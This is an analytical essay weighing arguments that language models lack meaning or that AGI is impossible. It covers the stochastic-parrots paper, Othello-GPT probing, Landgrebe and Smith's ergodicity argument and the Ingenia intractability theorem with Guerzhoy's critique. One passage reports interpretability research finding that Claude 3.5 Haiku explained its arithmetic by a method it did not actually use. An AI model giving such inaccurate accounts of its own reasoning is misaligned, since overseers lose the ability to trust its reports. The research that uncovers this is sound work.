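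People's tendency to imagine a mind behind text is a good reason not to trust the feeling that a chatbot understands. It isn't evidence that the feeling is wrong, since people also imagine minds behind text that a mind did produce. The tendency also explains less about what LLMs do now than about what ELIZA did. A sympathetic reader can find meaning in a vague reply, but whether an LLM's sum is correct or its program runs doesn't depend on the reader.

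### What the "stochastic parrots" paper claims

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind Gebru's departure from Google, combines the octopus argument with the ELIZA effect. It calls a language model "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities of how they combine and "without any reference to meaning". On this account, its output expresses no intent and draws on no model of the world or of the reader. The paper offers little new argument for this and relies mainly on Bender and Koller.

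Most of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" concerns issues other than understanding, beginning with the carbon emissions from training. It cites an estimate that training one translation model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. That figure includes an automated search for the best network design, which takes an unusually large amount of computation. Training BERT once needed about as much energy as one flight across America. The paper asks whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, who may lose their islands to the sea, to bear the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody builds comparable ones in Dhivehi, their language.

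"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argues that a huge dataset is not a fair sample of humanity. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit, and 67% of Reddit's American users in 2016 were men. Surveys put women and girls at no more than 15% of Wikipedia's editors. Filtering can skew the sample further. The builders of one large dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, mostly about sex, and so also removed pages that gay and transgender people had written about themselves. Models trained on such data repeat its prejudices, and text from one model can end up in the training data of the next. The paper recommends collecting only as much data as a team can afford to document.

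"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" attributes some of the harms it describes to the fluency of machine-generated text. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. Somebody might have questioned a clumsier translation. Extremists could also use a model to fill a message board with posts from imaginary supporters, so that recruits feel they are joining a large group.

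Nearly all of this would hold even if the claim about meaning were false. A model that understood every word would still use electricity and could still have learned prejudices from Reddit. The phrase "stochastic parrot" is much more famous than the rest of the paper, which is a pity, because the rest is better supported.

### How much meaning text can carry

The argument that text supplies only form, and so cannot yield meaning, has a gap at its third step, because people often learn about things that never appear in their data. Statisticians routinely infer hidden causes from the patterns those causes produce, and text contains many patterns produced by the world.

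*To Dissect an Octopus* develops this with an example about colours. Suppose O has never seen a colour, but has worked out from the messages where every colour word falls on scales from light to dark, warm to cool and vivid to washed out. He climbs ashore and A shows him what "light", "warm" and "vivid" look like. He can now use "lavender" correctly without ever having been shown lavender, which suggests that he learned part of the word's meaning from the messages. Bender granted in the same chat that a learner with a "toe hold" in the world could combine it with the structure of language "to get a long ways". Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tried something similar with real models in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022). They used a grid drawn in text to show a model what "left" meant, then tested it on related words such as "right". Small models struggled, but the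 largest version of GPT-3 could often extend what it had learned to the new words.

The text may even contain the toehold already. Bender and Koller acknowledge that the Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, in which a programmer states what a program should return for a given input, but they reply that a developer would have to equip the model to recognise them. *To Dissect an Octopus* disagrees, and seems to be right. After "assertEquals(f(x),", the next token is usually the value of f(x), so a model that predicts it well has to work out what the program does. The ordinary penalty for wrong predictions already pushes the model to do this, without anyone pointing out the tests.

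Some philosophers and cognitive scientists reject the second step instead. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that the meaning of a concept lies largely in how it relates to other concepts. This is plausible for a word such as "refund". Nobody can point at a refund, and somebody who knows how refunds relate to purchases, prices and complaints understands most of what the word means. If they are right, researchers cannot determine from the training data whether a model has meanings and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. The account works less well for "lavender", and Bender and Koller would answer that the relations between words still leave out what people use the words to do.

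Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière accept that words must connect to the world, but think the connection can be indirect. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) draws on a theory that an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and was selected for doing so. Text carries information about the world because people with experience of the world wrote it. Training on human feedback then selects for internal states that lead to accurate answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for the connection. How far this works depends on the feedback, because raters may reward answers that sound right, and a model selected for that will represent the raters' tastes as well as the facts.

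### Looking inside the models

Researchers would not expect a model that only stitched together familiar sequences to contain a representation of the situation those sequences describe. Kenneth Li and colleagues looked for one in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), using the board game Othello, in which players place discs on a 64-square board and flip their opponent's discs. They trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in about 20 million randomly generated games. They gave it each game only as a list of squares, without the rules or the board.

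Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move about 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another network without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, then tested it on those games. The error rate was about 0.02%. They also trained a smaller network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity. The probe was wrong on about 1.7% of squares, compared with roughly a quarter when it read a network with random weights. The researchers then altered Othello-GPT's activity so that the probe would read a different disc on one square. Othello-GPT's predictions changed to fit the altered board, with an average of about 0.1 mistaken squares instead of 2.7. The probe had therefore found information about the board that the network used, rather than a pattern that happened to match the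 board.

This is hard to reconcile with the description of a parrot, at least for Othello. But the list of moves in Othello completely determines the position, whereas ordinary text does not completely determine the situation it describes. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The best network gave valid routes almost every time, but the street map implied by its answers contained streets that do not and could not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, the network's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 67%. A system can evidently perform very well with an incoherent picture of the world, and the weakness appears only when conditions change.

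Evidence from full-sized language models is similarly mixed. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It found internal activity representing Texas between the question and the answer, "Austin". Replacing that activity with the activity for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". When the model added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated the sum while another found its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, however, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, an explanation it had learned from people's writing and not the method it had used.

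These experiments are evidence against the claim that LLMs have no model of anything, but they do not show that an LLM has communicative intents, which Bender and Koller's definition of meaning requires.

### Training beyond text, and Bender's position in 2026

Bender and Koller write that the octopus argument does not cover language models also trained on data beyond form, and that a model might learn meaning from text combined with photographs or with records of successful conversations. Today's leading chatbots have had such training, so the first step of the argument is false for them. Developers train them on captioned images, on people's ratings of their answers, and on problems whose solutions a computer can check. Many can also write a program, run it and see the result, which gives them the inputs and outputs that Bender and Koller deliberately left out of their Java example.

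Bender has not changed her conclusion. In her 2026 entry she writes that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are more complex than ELIZA but are still "only manipulating linguistic form", and she calls AI both a parlour trick and a marketing term. She discusses training on human ratings as an example of hidden labour, though under the 2020 paper's terms it should also matter for meaning. The octopus argument by itself no longer supports her claims about these products.

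She also makes an argument that does not depend on the training data. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, a February 2026 lecture, she describes communication as a joint activity between people who try to work out one another's intentions. In one example, A wonders whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. B says yes. A concludes that B thinks she should take it, and B replies, "I didn't say that." A and B have to settle between them what B has committed himself to, and studying the word "yes" would not reveal it. Bender and colleagues had already tied meaning to accountability in 2021, when they pointed out that synthetic text can enter a conversation without anyone being accountable for its truth.

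On this view, a chatbot does not mean anything by its words, however it was trained, because it is not a party to the conversation. This claim may be correct, but it is closer to Searle's Chinese room argument than to the octopus argument, since a system could lack understanding in this sense and still give excellent advice about bears. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the work a system can do, so the company could accept everything Bender says about communication and still pursue AGI. Her view matters more for work in which someone must be accountable for what they say, such as giving a diagnosis or a legal opinion. A hospital might have good reason to want a doctor to sign a diagnosis even if the software were right more often.

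## The argument that living intelligence cannot be modelled

Bender's view of communication allows for a machine that diagnoses patients better than any doctor without meaning anything it says. Landgrebe and Smith think that nobody will ever build such a machine. Their argument is the most developed version of the impossibility objection, and it draws on physics and statistics rather than on Gödel or the nature of meaning. In a review that shares the title of their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Saba (2022) called the book "perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI".

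They began with conversation. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that mathematics cannot model human dialogue, that a computer therefore cannot master it, and that anything deserving the name AGI would have to. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, extended the argument to human intelligence as a whole. They kept its core in a second edition in 2025, and Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defended it against critics in October 2026. The argument runs:

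1. Computers execute algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model.
2. Human intelligence is the work of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Nobody can model a complex system well enough to reproduce its behaviour.
4. A machine with human-level intelligence would need such a model.
5. So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense, contrasting complex systems with logic systems, whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. They count a large language model as a logic system, though an extremely complicated one, and the weather, the stock market and the brain as complex systems. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, goes through the seven features of complex systems that the book lists. For example, a complex system gains and loses parts, and the parts can change their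 functions. A steady supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium. It is also chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start can grow into a large one later. The argument in the 2026 paper relies mostly on another feature, non-ergodicity.

### A gamble that most players lose

A process is ergodic if its average over a long time equals its average over all possible cases. Rolling a die is ergodic in this sense. One person who rolls it a million times will average about 3.5, and so will a million people who roll it once each. For a quantity X that varies over time, the condition is

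(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T → ∞.

The left side is the average that one observer records over a period T, and E[X] is the average over all possible cases. If the condition holds, a long enough record of the past is a fair sample of the future. Otherwise, what an observer sees may depend on where the process started and what has happened to it since.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the failure with a gamble from Ole Peters's work on economics. In each round a coin toss multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the average wealth of all players grows by 5% a round. But a player with $100 who wins once and loses once goes up to $150 and then down to $90. That is a factor of 0.9 over two rounds, or √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, so a typical player loses about 5% a round.

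The gap becomes enormous over time. After 100 rounds the average wealth is about $13,000, while a player who has won exactly half the tosses has 52 cents. A player must win at least 56 tosses to come out ahead, and about one in seven will. A few players who win huge amounts pull up the average, so anybody who joined the game because of it would probably regret it.

The gamble is easy to model, however. All the figures above come from a few lines of arithmetic. A player's wealth is non-ergodic, but the coin's odds are fixed, and a program given the results of a few hundred tosses could estimate them and forecast the spread of outcomes. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which they think lack recurrent patterns of this kind. They may be right, but the gamble shows that non-ergodicity alone does not make a process impossible to model mathematically.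 Landgrebe and Smith also have to show that human thought and conversation have no underlying process as regular as the coin.

### From the gamble to training data

The link to AI is the way that learning systems generalise. Training lowers the average penalty on a set of examples,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f is the model, xᵢ an input, yᵢ the desired output and ℓ the penalty for the difference. What developers care about is the average penalty on the cases the model will meet in use. Standard theory links the two averages on the assumption that the training examples and the later cases come from the same fixed probability distribution.

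Landgrebe and Smith argue that, for human intelligence, the distribution a model is trained on will never match the one it meets in use. They reason that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so no record of what people have done is an adequate sample of what they will do. Excellent results on the training distribution therefore guarantee nothing about how the model will perform in use.

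The last step is correct but weaker than it sounds, because a system without a guarantee may still work. How well it works depends on how far the new cases differ from the old ones and on what the system has learned, and the argument doesn't measure either. Landgrebe and Smith write the mismatch as D₁ ∪ D₀ ≠ D₀, which, read as a statement about sets of cases, means only that the future contains something the training data lacked. The same is true for people, who also have only the past to learn from, and for every spam filter. In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith used spam filtering as their example of a job that suits machine learning.

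In their 2019 paper, Landgrebe and Smith made testable claims. They named three "insurmountable" hurdles to a machine that converses convincingly: no known type of mathematical model fits dialogue, human conversation varies too much for any amount of data to cover it, and speakers leave some of their meaning implicit, so it cannot be found in the words alone. They concluded that a machine could manage dialogue only in "highly restricted contexts". To count as an AGI by their standard, it would have to talk about an open-ended variety of topics without requiring special effort from the human.

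ChatGPT appeared three years later, and people were soon talking to it about almost anything. It also made things up. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) mention invented journal articles and "entire valleys in Switzerland", and attribute such errors to inputs that were poorly represented in the training data or absent from it. This supports their view that a model performs worse as it moves away from its data. But their 2019 argument ruled out a system that could converse on so many subjects. They have since replied that ChatGPT is still narrow AI, because it can respond only to prompts related to its training material. By that definition, a narrow system can cover nearly everything people have ever written about, so calling ChatGPT narrow doesn't imply much of a limit on what it can discuss.

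### Arguments that a machine must be able to do it

Some defenders of AGI think they can show in advance that it is possible, and the 2026 paper addresses two of their arguments. The first is the universal approximation theorem, which mathematicians proved in 1989. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any margin of error, however small, there is a neural network with a single hidden layer (one set of units between input and output) that stays within that margin everywhere in the region. So if intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to responses, some network can match it as closely as anyone likes.

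Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem proves only that such a network exists, not that training on a limited amount of data would find it. They are right, so the theorem doesn't prove that AGI is achievable. They add that the theorem requires a fixed function on a bounded region, whereas life is open-ended and keeps changing. This objection is less convincing. The right answer to "Who is the prime minister?" changes, but a function that takes the question, the date and the latest news as inputs can stay fixed.

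The physicalist argument starts from the brain. According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine, which is an idealised computer, can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a much bolder principle about nature, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Then:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
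2. Physical laws govern how it changes. In quantum mechanics, an isolated system evolves over a time t according to U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ), where H, the Hamiltonian, describes the system's energy and ħ is a constant of nature.
3. By Deutsch's principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate that evolution to any precision.
4. So nothing in principle stops a machine from doing what a brain does.

Landgrebe and Smith describe their position as a version of strict materialism, and their answer does not appeal to a soul. They first reply that Deutsch's principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. They add that the simulation would need the right H and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, along with the surroundings that the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with. Nobody has such a model or could measure the starting state. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes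 to copy a brain particle by particle, but AI companies are trying to build AGI by training networks.

Their remaining reply concedes too much. Even an exact simulation of one brain, they say, would only reproduce a single path of a non-ergodic system, and would not be a predictive model of an open environment. But an accountant's brain isn't such a model either, and she does her job. A perfect simulation of her brain, with suitable inputs, would be as good as she is at accounting and at everything else she does with her mind, and most people would call that an AGI.

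A third argument, against premise 4, appeals to evolution. Natural selection produced human intelligence with no foresight and no model of a brain. Intelligence can therefore arise without anyone first understanding it, and engineers, who can plan ahead and borrow from nature's results, might produce it faster. The 2026 paper doesn't discuss this argument, but Landgrebe and Smith have elsewhere rejected the idea of machine evolution. They say that nobody has a mathematical account of evolution that would let engineers run the process on a computer. They add that a machine's designers fix the space of states it can be in, whereas living things keep acquiring new kinds of parts and functions.

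Evolution also took billions of years and a planet full of organisms, so it doesn't show that people could get the same result with their resources. But it does show that producing a thing is different from modelling it, and so does training a neural network. Landgrebe and Smith call the product of training "implicit" mathematics, in contrast to equations a mathematician has thought up. Premise 1 still holds on that description, since a trained network is a mathematical model. The difficulty of writing down equations for the brain matters much less, though, because nobody has to write them. Simon adds that training has some of the features on the book's list. For instance, it is non-ergodic, because a network often settles into one local solution and never explores the others. So if intelligence needs complexity, computers may be able to supply some of it.

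### Rapaport's objections

Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, grants that the brain is a complex system but denies that much follows from this.

Rapaport first questions the book's claim of impossibility for "a priori reasons of mathematics", for which it gives the halting problem as an example. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, by showing that assuming one exists leads to a contradiction. Rapaport finds no such proof about complex systems in the book. (Van Rooij and her colleagues claim to have one about learning human behaviour from data, which they call the Ingenia theorem.) He finds instead a survey of existing methods that fall short, together with phrases such as "any existing form of mathematics" and "any known type of mathematical model". The book adds that a sufficient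 advance would have to go further than the invention of calculus, and cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out such an advance. Rapaport replies that physicists before Newton and Leibniz might have said the same about calculus.

Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, but well-tested laws of physics forbid perpetual motion, and nobody has found a law that forbids intelligent machines. Their evidence is that nobody knows how to model a brain, which does not show that it is impossible.

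Rapaport next objects that AGI does not require a copy of a brain. He distinguishes simulating a person's behaviour, which means producing the same outputs from the same inputs by any method, from emulating it, which means also going through the same inner steps. He thinks simulation is enough for AGI, and the machine only has to fall somewhere in the range of human ability. This fits how people outside the dispute use the term. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI mainly by the work a system can do, much as OpenAI's charter does. Landgrebe and Smith's own definition also includes a machine that copes with the problems of the human world about as adequately as people do.

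Simon makes a similar point with hurricanes. Meteorologists can't predict to the minute when a particular storm will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, engineers might build something with human-level intelligence even if they can't reproduce any particular person. According to the book, even an approximate model of a complex system will "deviate exponentially from reality". That is a serious problem for a long-range forecast of one storm or one person's life, but it matters less for a system that keeps receiving new information, as a chatbot does with each message.

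Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demand perfect models. They say that mathematicians cannot model even a parrot's response to a new situation at any level of exactness. When Rapaport asked what turbulence had to do with cognition, they answered that the brain's blood vessels are full of it, and that electric currents spread through the brain in patterns resembling it. Their answer somewhat supports Rapaport, since a computer has no blood flow.

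Rapaport's last main objection is that people also get by without exact predictions. The book says that self-driving cars need "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof". Rapaport observes that human drivers don't have that reliability either, and suggests comparing the number of serious accidents that self-driving cars and human drivers have instead. He also argues that a mind must work with partial models, because a mind that took in everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

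### Whether the 2026 paper answers him

The argument depends on what "well enough" means in premise 3. The book calls a good enough model "adequate and synoptic", which Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, explains as accurate enough to be reliable in the context where someone needs it. If the model's purpose is to predict what a particular brain will do, premise 3 is very likely true, but premise 4 is false, because an AGI would not have to do that. If the purpose is to perform most intellectual tasks as well as people do, premise 4 is true, but premise 3 then amounts to the conclusion the argument was supposed to prove, that no computer could perform those tasks. The features of complex systems are good evidence only for the first version of premise 3.

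Landgrebe and Smith's 2026 paper doesn't mention Rapaport, but it bears on all his objections. They largely drop the claim of impossibility. They now say that simulating a brain may be possible in principle, and that their case concerns the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models. They still hold that no machine will *ever* achieve AGI. These positions are consistent, but they amount to calling AGI infeasible, meaning out of reach with any resources people could have. The abstract still uses the phrase "mathematically impossible". A claim of infeasibility needs evidence about engineering, which can change.

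Proponents argue that a partial model would not be enough, because illness or intoxication affecting part of the brain already impairs thought, so intelligence must require the whole system. This shows only that brains need their parts. An injured wing also stops a bird from flying, but aeroplanes fly without feathers, so a system built differently from a brain might not need the same parts to be intelligent.

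On acting without prediction, they write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what they mean by intelligence. They don't explain how. They believe that the brain is entirely physical, so on their view some physical mechanism must be responsible, and they would have to show that no machine could use that mechanism or an equivalent.

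They also criticise the benchmarks that companies cite as signs of progress, while granting that faulty tests cannot prove AGI impossible. They expect better tests, using new material kept out of training, to show that machines can't handle token sequences absent from their training data. Taken literally, that prediction is already false, because Othello-GPT handled openings it had never been trained on, and most long questions that people type into a chatbot are new sequences. A milder prediction, that performance gets worse as situations become less familiar, fits the Manhattan taxi network's trouble with closed streets. This weakness is real but a matter of degree, and the argument from complex systems does not show how far engineers can reduce it.

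## The claimed proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Rapaport looked for a proof of impossibility in Landgrebe and Smith's book and did not find one. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that human thought is a form of computation, so some algorithm must behave exactly as people do. But they claim that nobody could find that algorithm, or even a rough approximation of it, by training on examples of human behaviour, because the search would take far too long. They call this the Ingenia theorem, after an imaginary engineer.

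The proof is valid, but it applies to a harder problem than learning human behaviour.

### What "intractable" means

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size *n*, such as n² or n³. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, with an input of size 100, an algorithm that needs n² steps finishes in a hundred-thousandth of a second, while one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 40 trillion years. A faster computer hardly helps the second algorithm, since each extra unit of *n* doubles its running time.

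NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. One example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can each be set to true or false so that the whole formula comes out true. Checking a proposed setting is quick, but finding one may mean trying an enormous number of them when the formula has many variables. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be turned into it in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

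Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. This amounts to believing that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time, but nobody has proved it. So even a faultless proof that a problem is NP-hard shows that it is intractable only if P ≠ NP. This is a minor worry, because P ≠ NP is about as well supported as an unproven assumption can be.

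### Dr. Ingenia's problem

Dr. Ingenia wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning and has every advantage. The data contains no errors and comes straight from the true distribution of human behaviour. Ingenia can also use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues call the task AI-by-Learning and state it like this. Given a number K and a way of sampling from a distribution D, find a program L, no longer than K, for an algorithm A that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

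Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The symbols mean the following:

- *s* is a situation, written as a string of *n* zeros and ones, so *n* measures how complicated situations can be. Pr is the probability over situations drawn from D.
- D produces pairs (*s*, *b*), where *b* is something a person might do in situation *s*.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those that people might display in *s*. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is therefore the chance that a random guess is human-like.
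- A(s) is what the algorithm does in *s*. A comes from whatever class of algorithms Ingenia prefers, provided the class includes at least something like simple neural networks.
- K is the memory available for storing the program.
- ε(n) is the margin by which A must beat random guessing, and δ(n) is the probability that training produces such an A at all. Both only have to be non-negligible, which means at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed *d* once *n* is large enough.

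This is a very low bar. Suppose there are two possible behaviours and people display only one in each situation, so guessing is right half the time. With *n* = 100 and *d* = 2, the algorithm needs to be right 50.01% of the time, and Ingenia's training is allowed to fail on 9,999 attempts out of 10,000. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if even this is intractable, real engineers with messy data and higher standards must face a harder problem.

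### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof borrows its difficulty from another problem. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, settled a long-standing question by proving that learning efficient programs from examples is NP-hard. Van Rooij and colleagues use a version of this result that they call Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies samples (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit, along with a size limit *k* and a promise that one of these is true:

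- *Perfect:* some efficient program M of size at most *k* always gets *y* right, so Pr[M(x) = y] = 1.
- *Chance:* every program M of size at most *k* has Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with δ(n) above.

The extra term shrinks extremely fast. With *n* = 100 and δ = 0.1 it is about 10⁻¹⁹, so "Chance" means that no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which of the two cases holds. This is intractable even though the cases are very different, because a perfect program may exist without anyone being able to find it in a reasonable time.

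The argument then runs by contradiction:

1. Suppose some learning method solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each *x* as a situation and each *y* as the human-like behaviour, set K equal to *k*, and give the samples to the learning method.
3. Test the algorithm it produces on fresh samples and count the correct answers.
4. Repeat this many times, though still only a polynomial number of times, and keep the algorithm with the best score.
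5. If that algorithm clearly beats chance, answer "Perfect". Otherwise answer "Chance".

The answer will almost certainly be right. If "Chance" is true, no program of the permitted size can do noticeably better than a coin flip, so the best one won't. If "Perfect" is true, a good program exists, each round of training has a fair chance of producing one that does better than a coin flip, and enough rounds make success nearly certain. The procedure takes polynomial time, so it would solve an intractable problem quickly, which means the supposed learning method cannot exist.

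### Decoys and makeism

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, or even like one coherent capacity of it, such as language. They argue that engineers cannot avoid the problem by building the capacities one at a time, because combining them would then have to be intractable. They also argue that existing systems cannot have solved an intractable problem, because their developers trained them in months or years, and so must be "decoys" that look human-like in casual use but not under rigorous testing.

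The claim about existing systems does not follow, even if the theorem applies to human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues write that these systems miss the low standard set in the theorem. But that standard concerns what happens as *n* grows without limit, so it does not apply to a single system tested on situations of a given size. Language models also appear to do far better than chance at one human behaviour, since they predict the next word of a person's text much more often than a random guess would. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that text is a small part of what people do. That may be true, but it is an observation about present systems and does not follow from the theorem. They also advise anyone who finds an AI very human-like that "you are not testing it critically enough", which, taken literally, means that a tester could never report that a system had passed.

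Van Rooij and colleagues are mainly concerned with psychology, where their case is stronger. They coin the word "makeism" for an approach, found in both early and recent cognitive science, that assumes people can build cognition in a computer and that building it is enough to explain it. Some makeists add that nobody can explain cognition without building it. Van Rooij and colleagues reject the first assumption because of the theorem, but they have a separate argument against the second. Many different algorithms will sort a list, and someone who sees only the sorted lists cannot tell which algorithm produced them. Similarly, a machine could behave just like a person and work quite differently inside. This is a good argument, and it would still hold if somebody built an AGI.

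Van Rooij and Guest have since pressed the point. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they warn psychologists against a field with a history of "conflating artifacts for theories of cognition". A Radboud University press release gives their comparison with tide tables, which let people predict high water long before anyone knew what caused the tides.

### Guerzhoy's reply

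Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found the gap in the proof. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he argues that D means two different things. D is the distribution of human behaviour when van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning, but in step 2 of the proof it is whatever distribution the instance of Perfect-vs-Chance contains. A method that learned human behaviour very well might be useless on that distribution, in which case the procedure would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published van Rooij and colleagues' paper, published Guerzhoy's reply in 2026 under a slightly different title.

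The appendix of the original paper removes the ambiguity by requiring a method that works for any distribution. The proof is then valid, but it is no longer specifically about people. Ingenia may use any method, but knowledge of human beings doesn't help, because the samples need not come from them. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy describes what remains as a proof that, given standard assumptions, some functions are easy to compute but impossible to learn efficiently, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

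Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by applying the proof to ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs sorted into categories. If "human behaviour" were replaced with "the right labels for ImageNet", the rest of the proof would stay the same. It would then show that computers cannot learn to label ImageNet, which they have done well since 2012. A defender might reply that ImageNet is a single collection of limited size, or that networks do not label pictures in the way people see them. Neither reply applies to Guerzhoy's simpler example, which is learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below a fixed value. This is easy for images of any size, but the same reasoning would make it intractable.

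NP-hardness describes the worst case. SAT is NP-hard, but a computer can solve it quickly if every clause of the formula contains at most two variables. The hardness of SAT in general therefore doesn't show that a particular formula is hard. Van Rooij and colleagues would likewise have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. They say that their idealised conditions give a lower bound on the difficulty facing real engineers. Guerzhoy replies that the result is not a real bound, because they made the problem easier in some ways, by supplying perfect data, but harder in another, by allowing any distribution.

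The closest van Rooij's side comes to an answer is that D is not completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to sample from it in polynomial time. Guerzhoy points out that this requirement excludes little. A computer can easily produce gibberish that no person would utter. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website on language studies, reported a talk in which van Rooij presented the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". If that is a condition of the theorem, it matters a great deal, because engineers make such assumptions whenever they choose a design.

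Guerzhoy also considers a possible repair to the proof. People can follow algorithms with pen and paper, including encryption methods designed to defeat prediction, so some human behaviour may be unlearnable. He answers that recording the intermediate steps could make such behaviour much easier to learn, and that hiding a secret key from the learner makes the task hopeless for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Another problem with the repair is that van Rooij and colleagues require Ingenia's algorithm only to beat chance on average. If people spend a tiny part of their lives encrypting messages by hand, an algorithm could fail at all of it and still easily beat chance overall.

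Even a correct proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable would not rule out AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, because a system might do accounts very well in a way no accountant would.

### Why structure matters

Learning depends heavily on structure, as a small example shows. Suppose a rule takes ten bits and outputs yes or no. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs, each with two possible outputs, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits. A learner that treats all of them as equally likely cannot generalise. After it has seen the outputs for 1,000 inputs, nearly 17 million rules still fit, and exactly half of them output yes for any particular unseen input, so the learner has to guess.

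If the learner instead assumes that the rule copies one of the ten bits, only ten rules are possible. Each wrong rule matches a random example half the time, so the chance that any of them matches all of ten random examples is less than 1%. The learner can therefore almost certainly identify the rule from ten examples, while the learner that made no assumptions could not do so from a thousand.

The assumption that the rule copies a bit is an inductive bias, and it works only if it suits the problem. If the true rule were "yes when the number of ones is odd", the learner would fail however many examples it saw. No-free-lunch theorems show more generally that, averaged over all possible problems, no learning method does better than any other. Methods succeed in practice because the problems people care about are a small and unusual selection. Guerzhoy cites convolutional networks, the design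 that first did well on ImageNet. They detect the same small patterns anywhere in a picture, which is useful for photographs but would not be for random dots.

The ten-bit example illustrates inductive bias, not NP-hardness. It counts the examples a learner needs at one small size, whereas NP-hardness concerns how computing time grows with *n*. In Perfect-vs-Chance, the limit on program size is already a useful bias, and a moderate number of examples would be enough to rule out the bad programs. Finding the good one is the slow part. Structure can also shorten that search (with *n* bits there are only *n* copying rules to try), but whether it does has to be worked out for each problem.

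Nobody has worked it out for human behaviour, and Guerzhoy accepts that engineers may never find a good enough bias, but he denies that anyone has proved they can't. He also puts the evolutionary argument in computational terms, arguing that if no physical process can tractably produce language users, human beings are an absurdly lucky accident.

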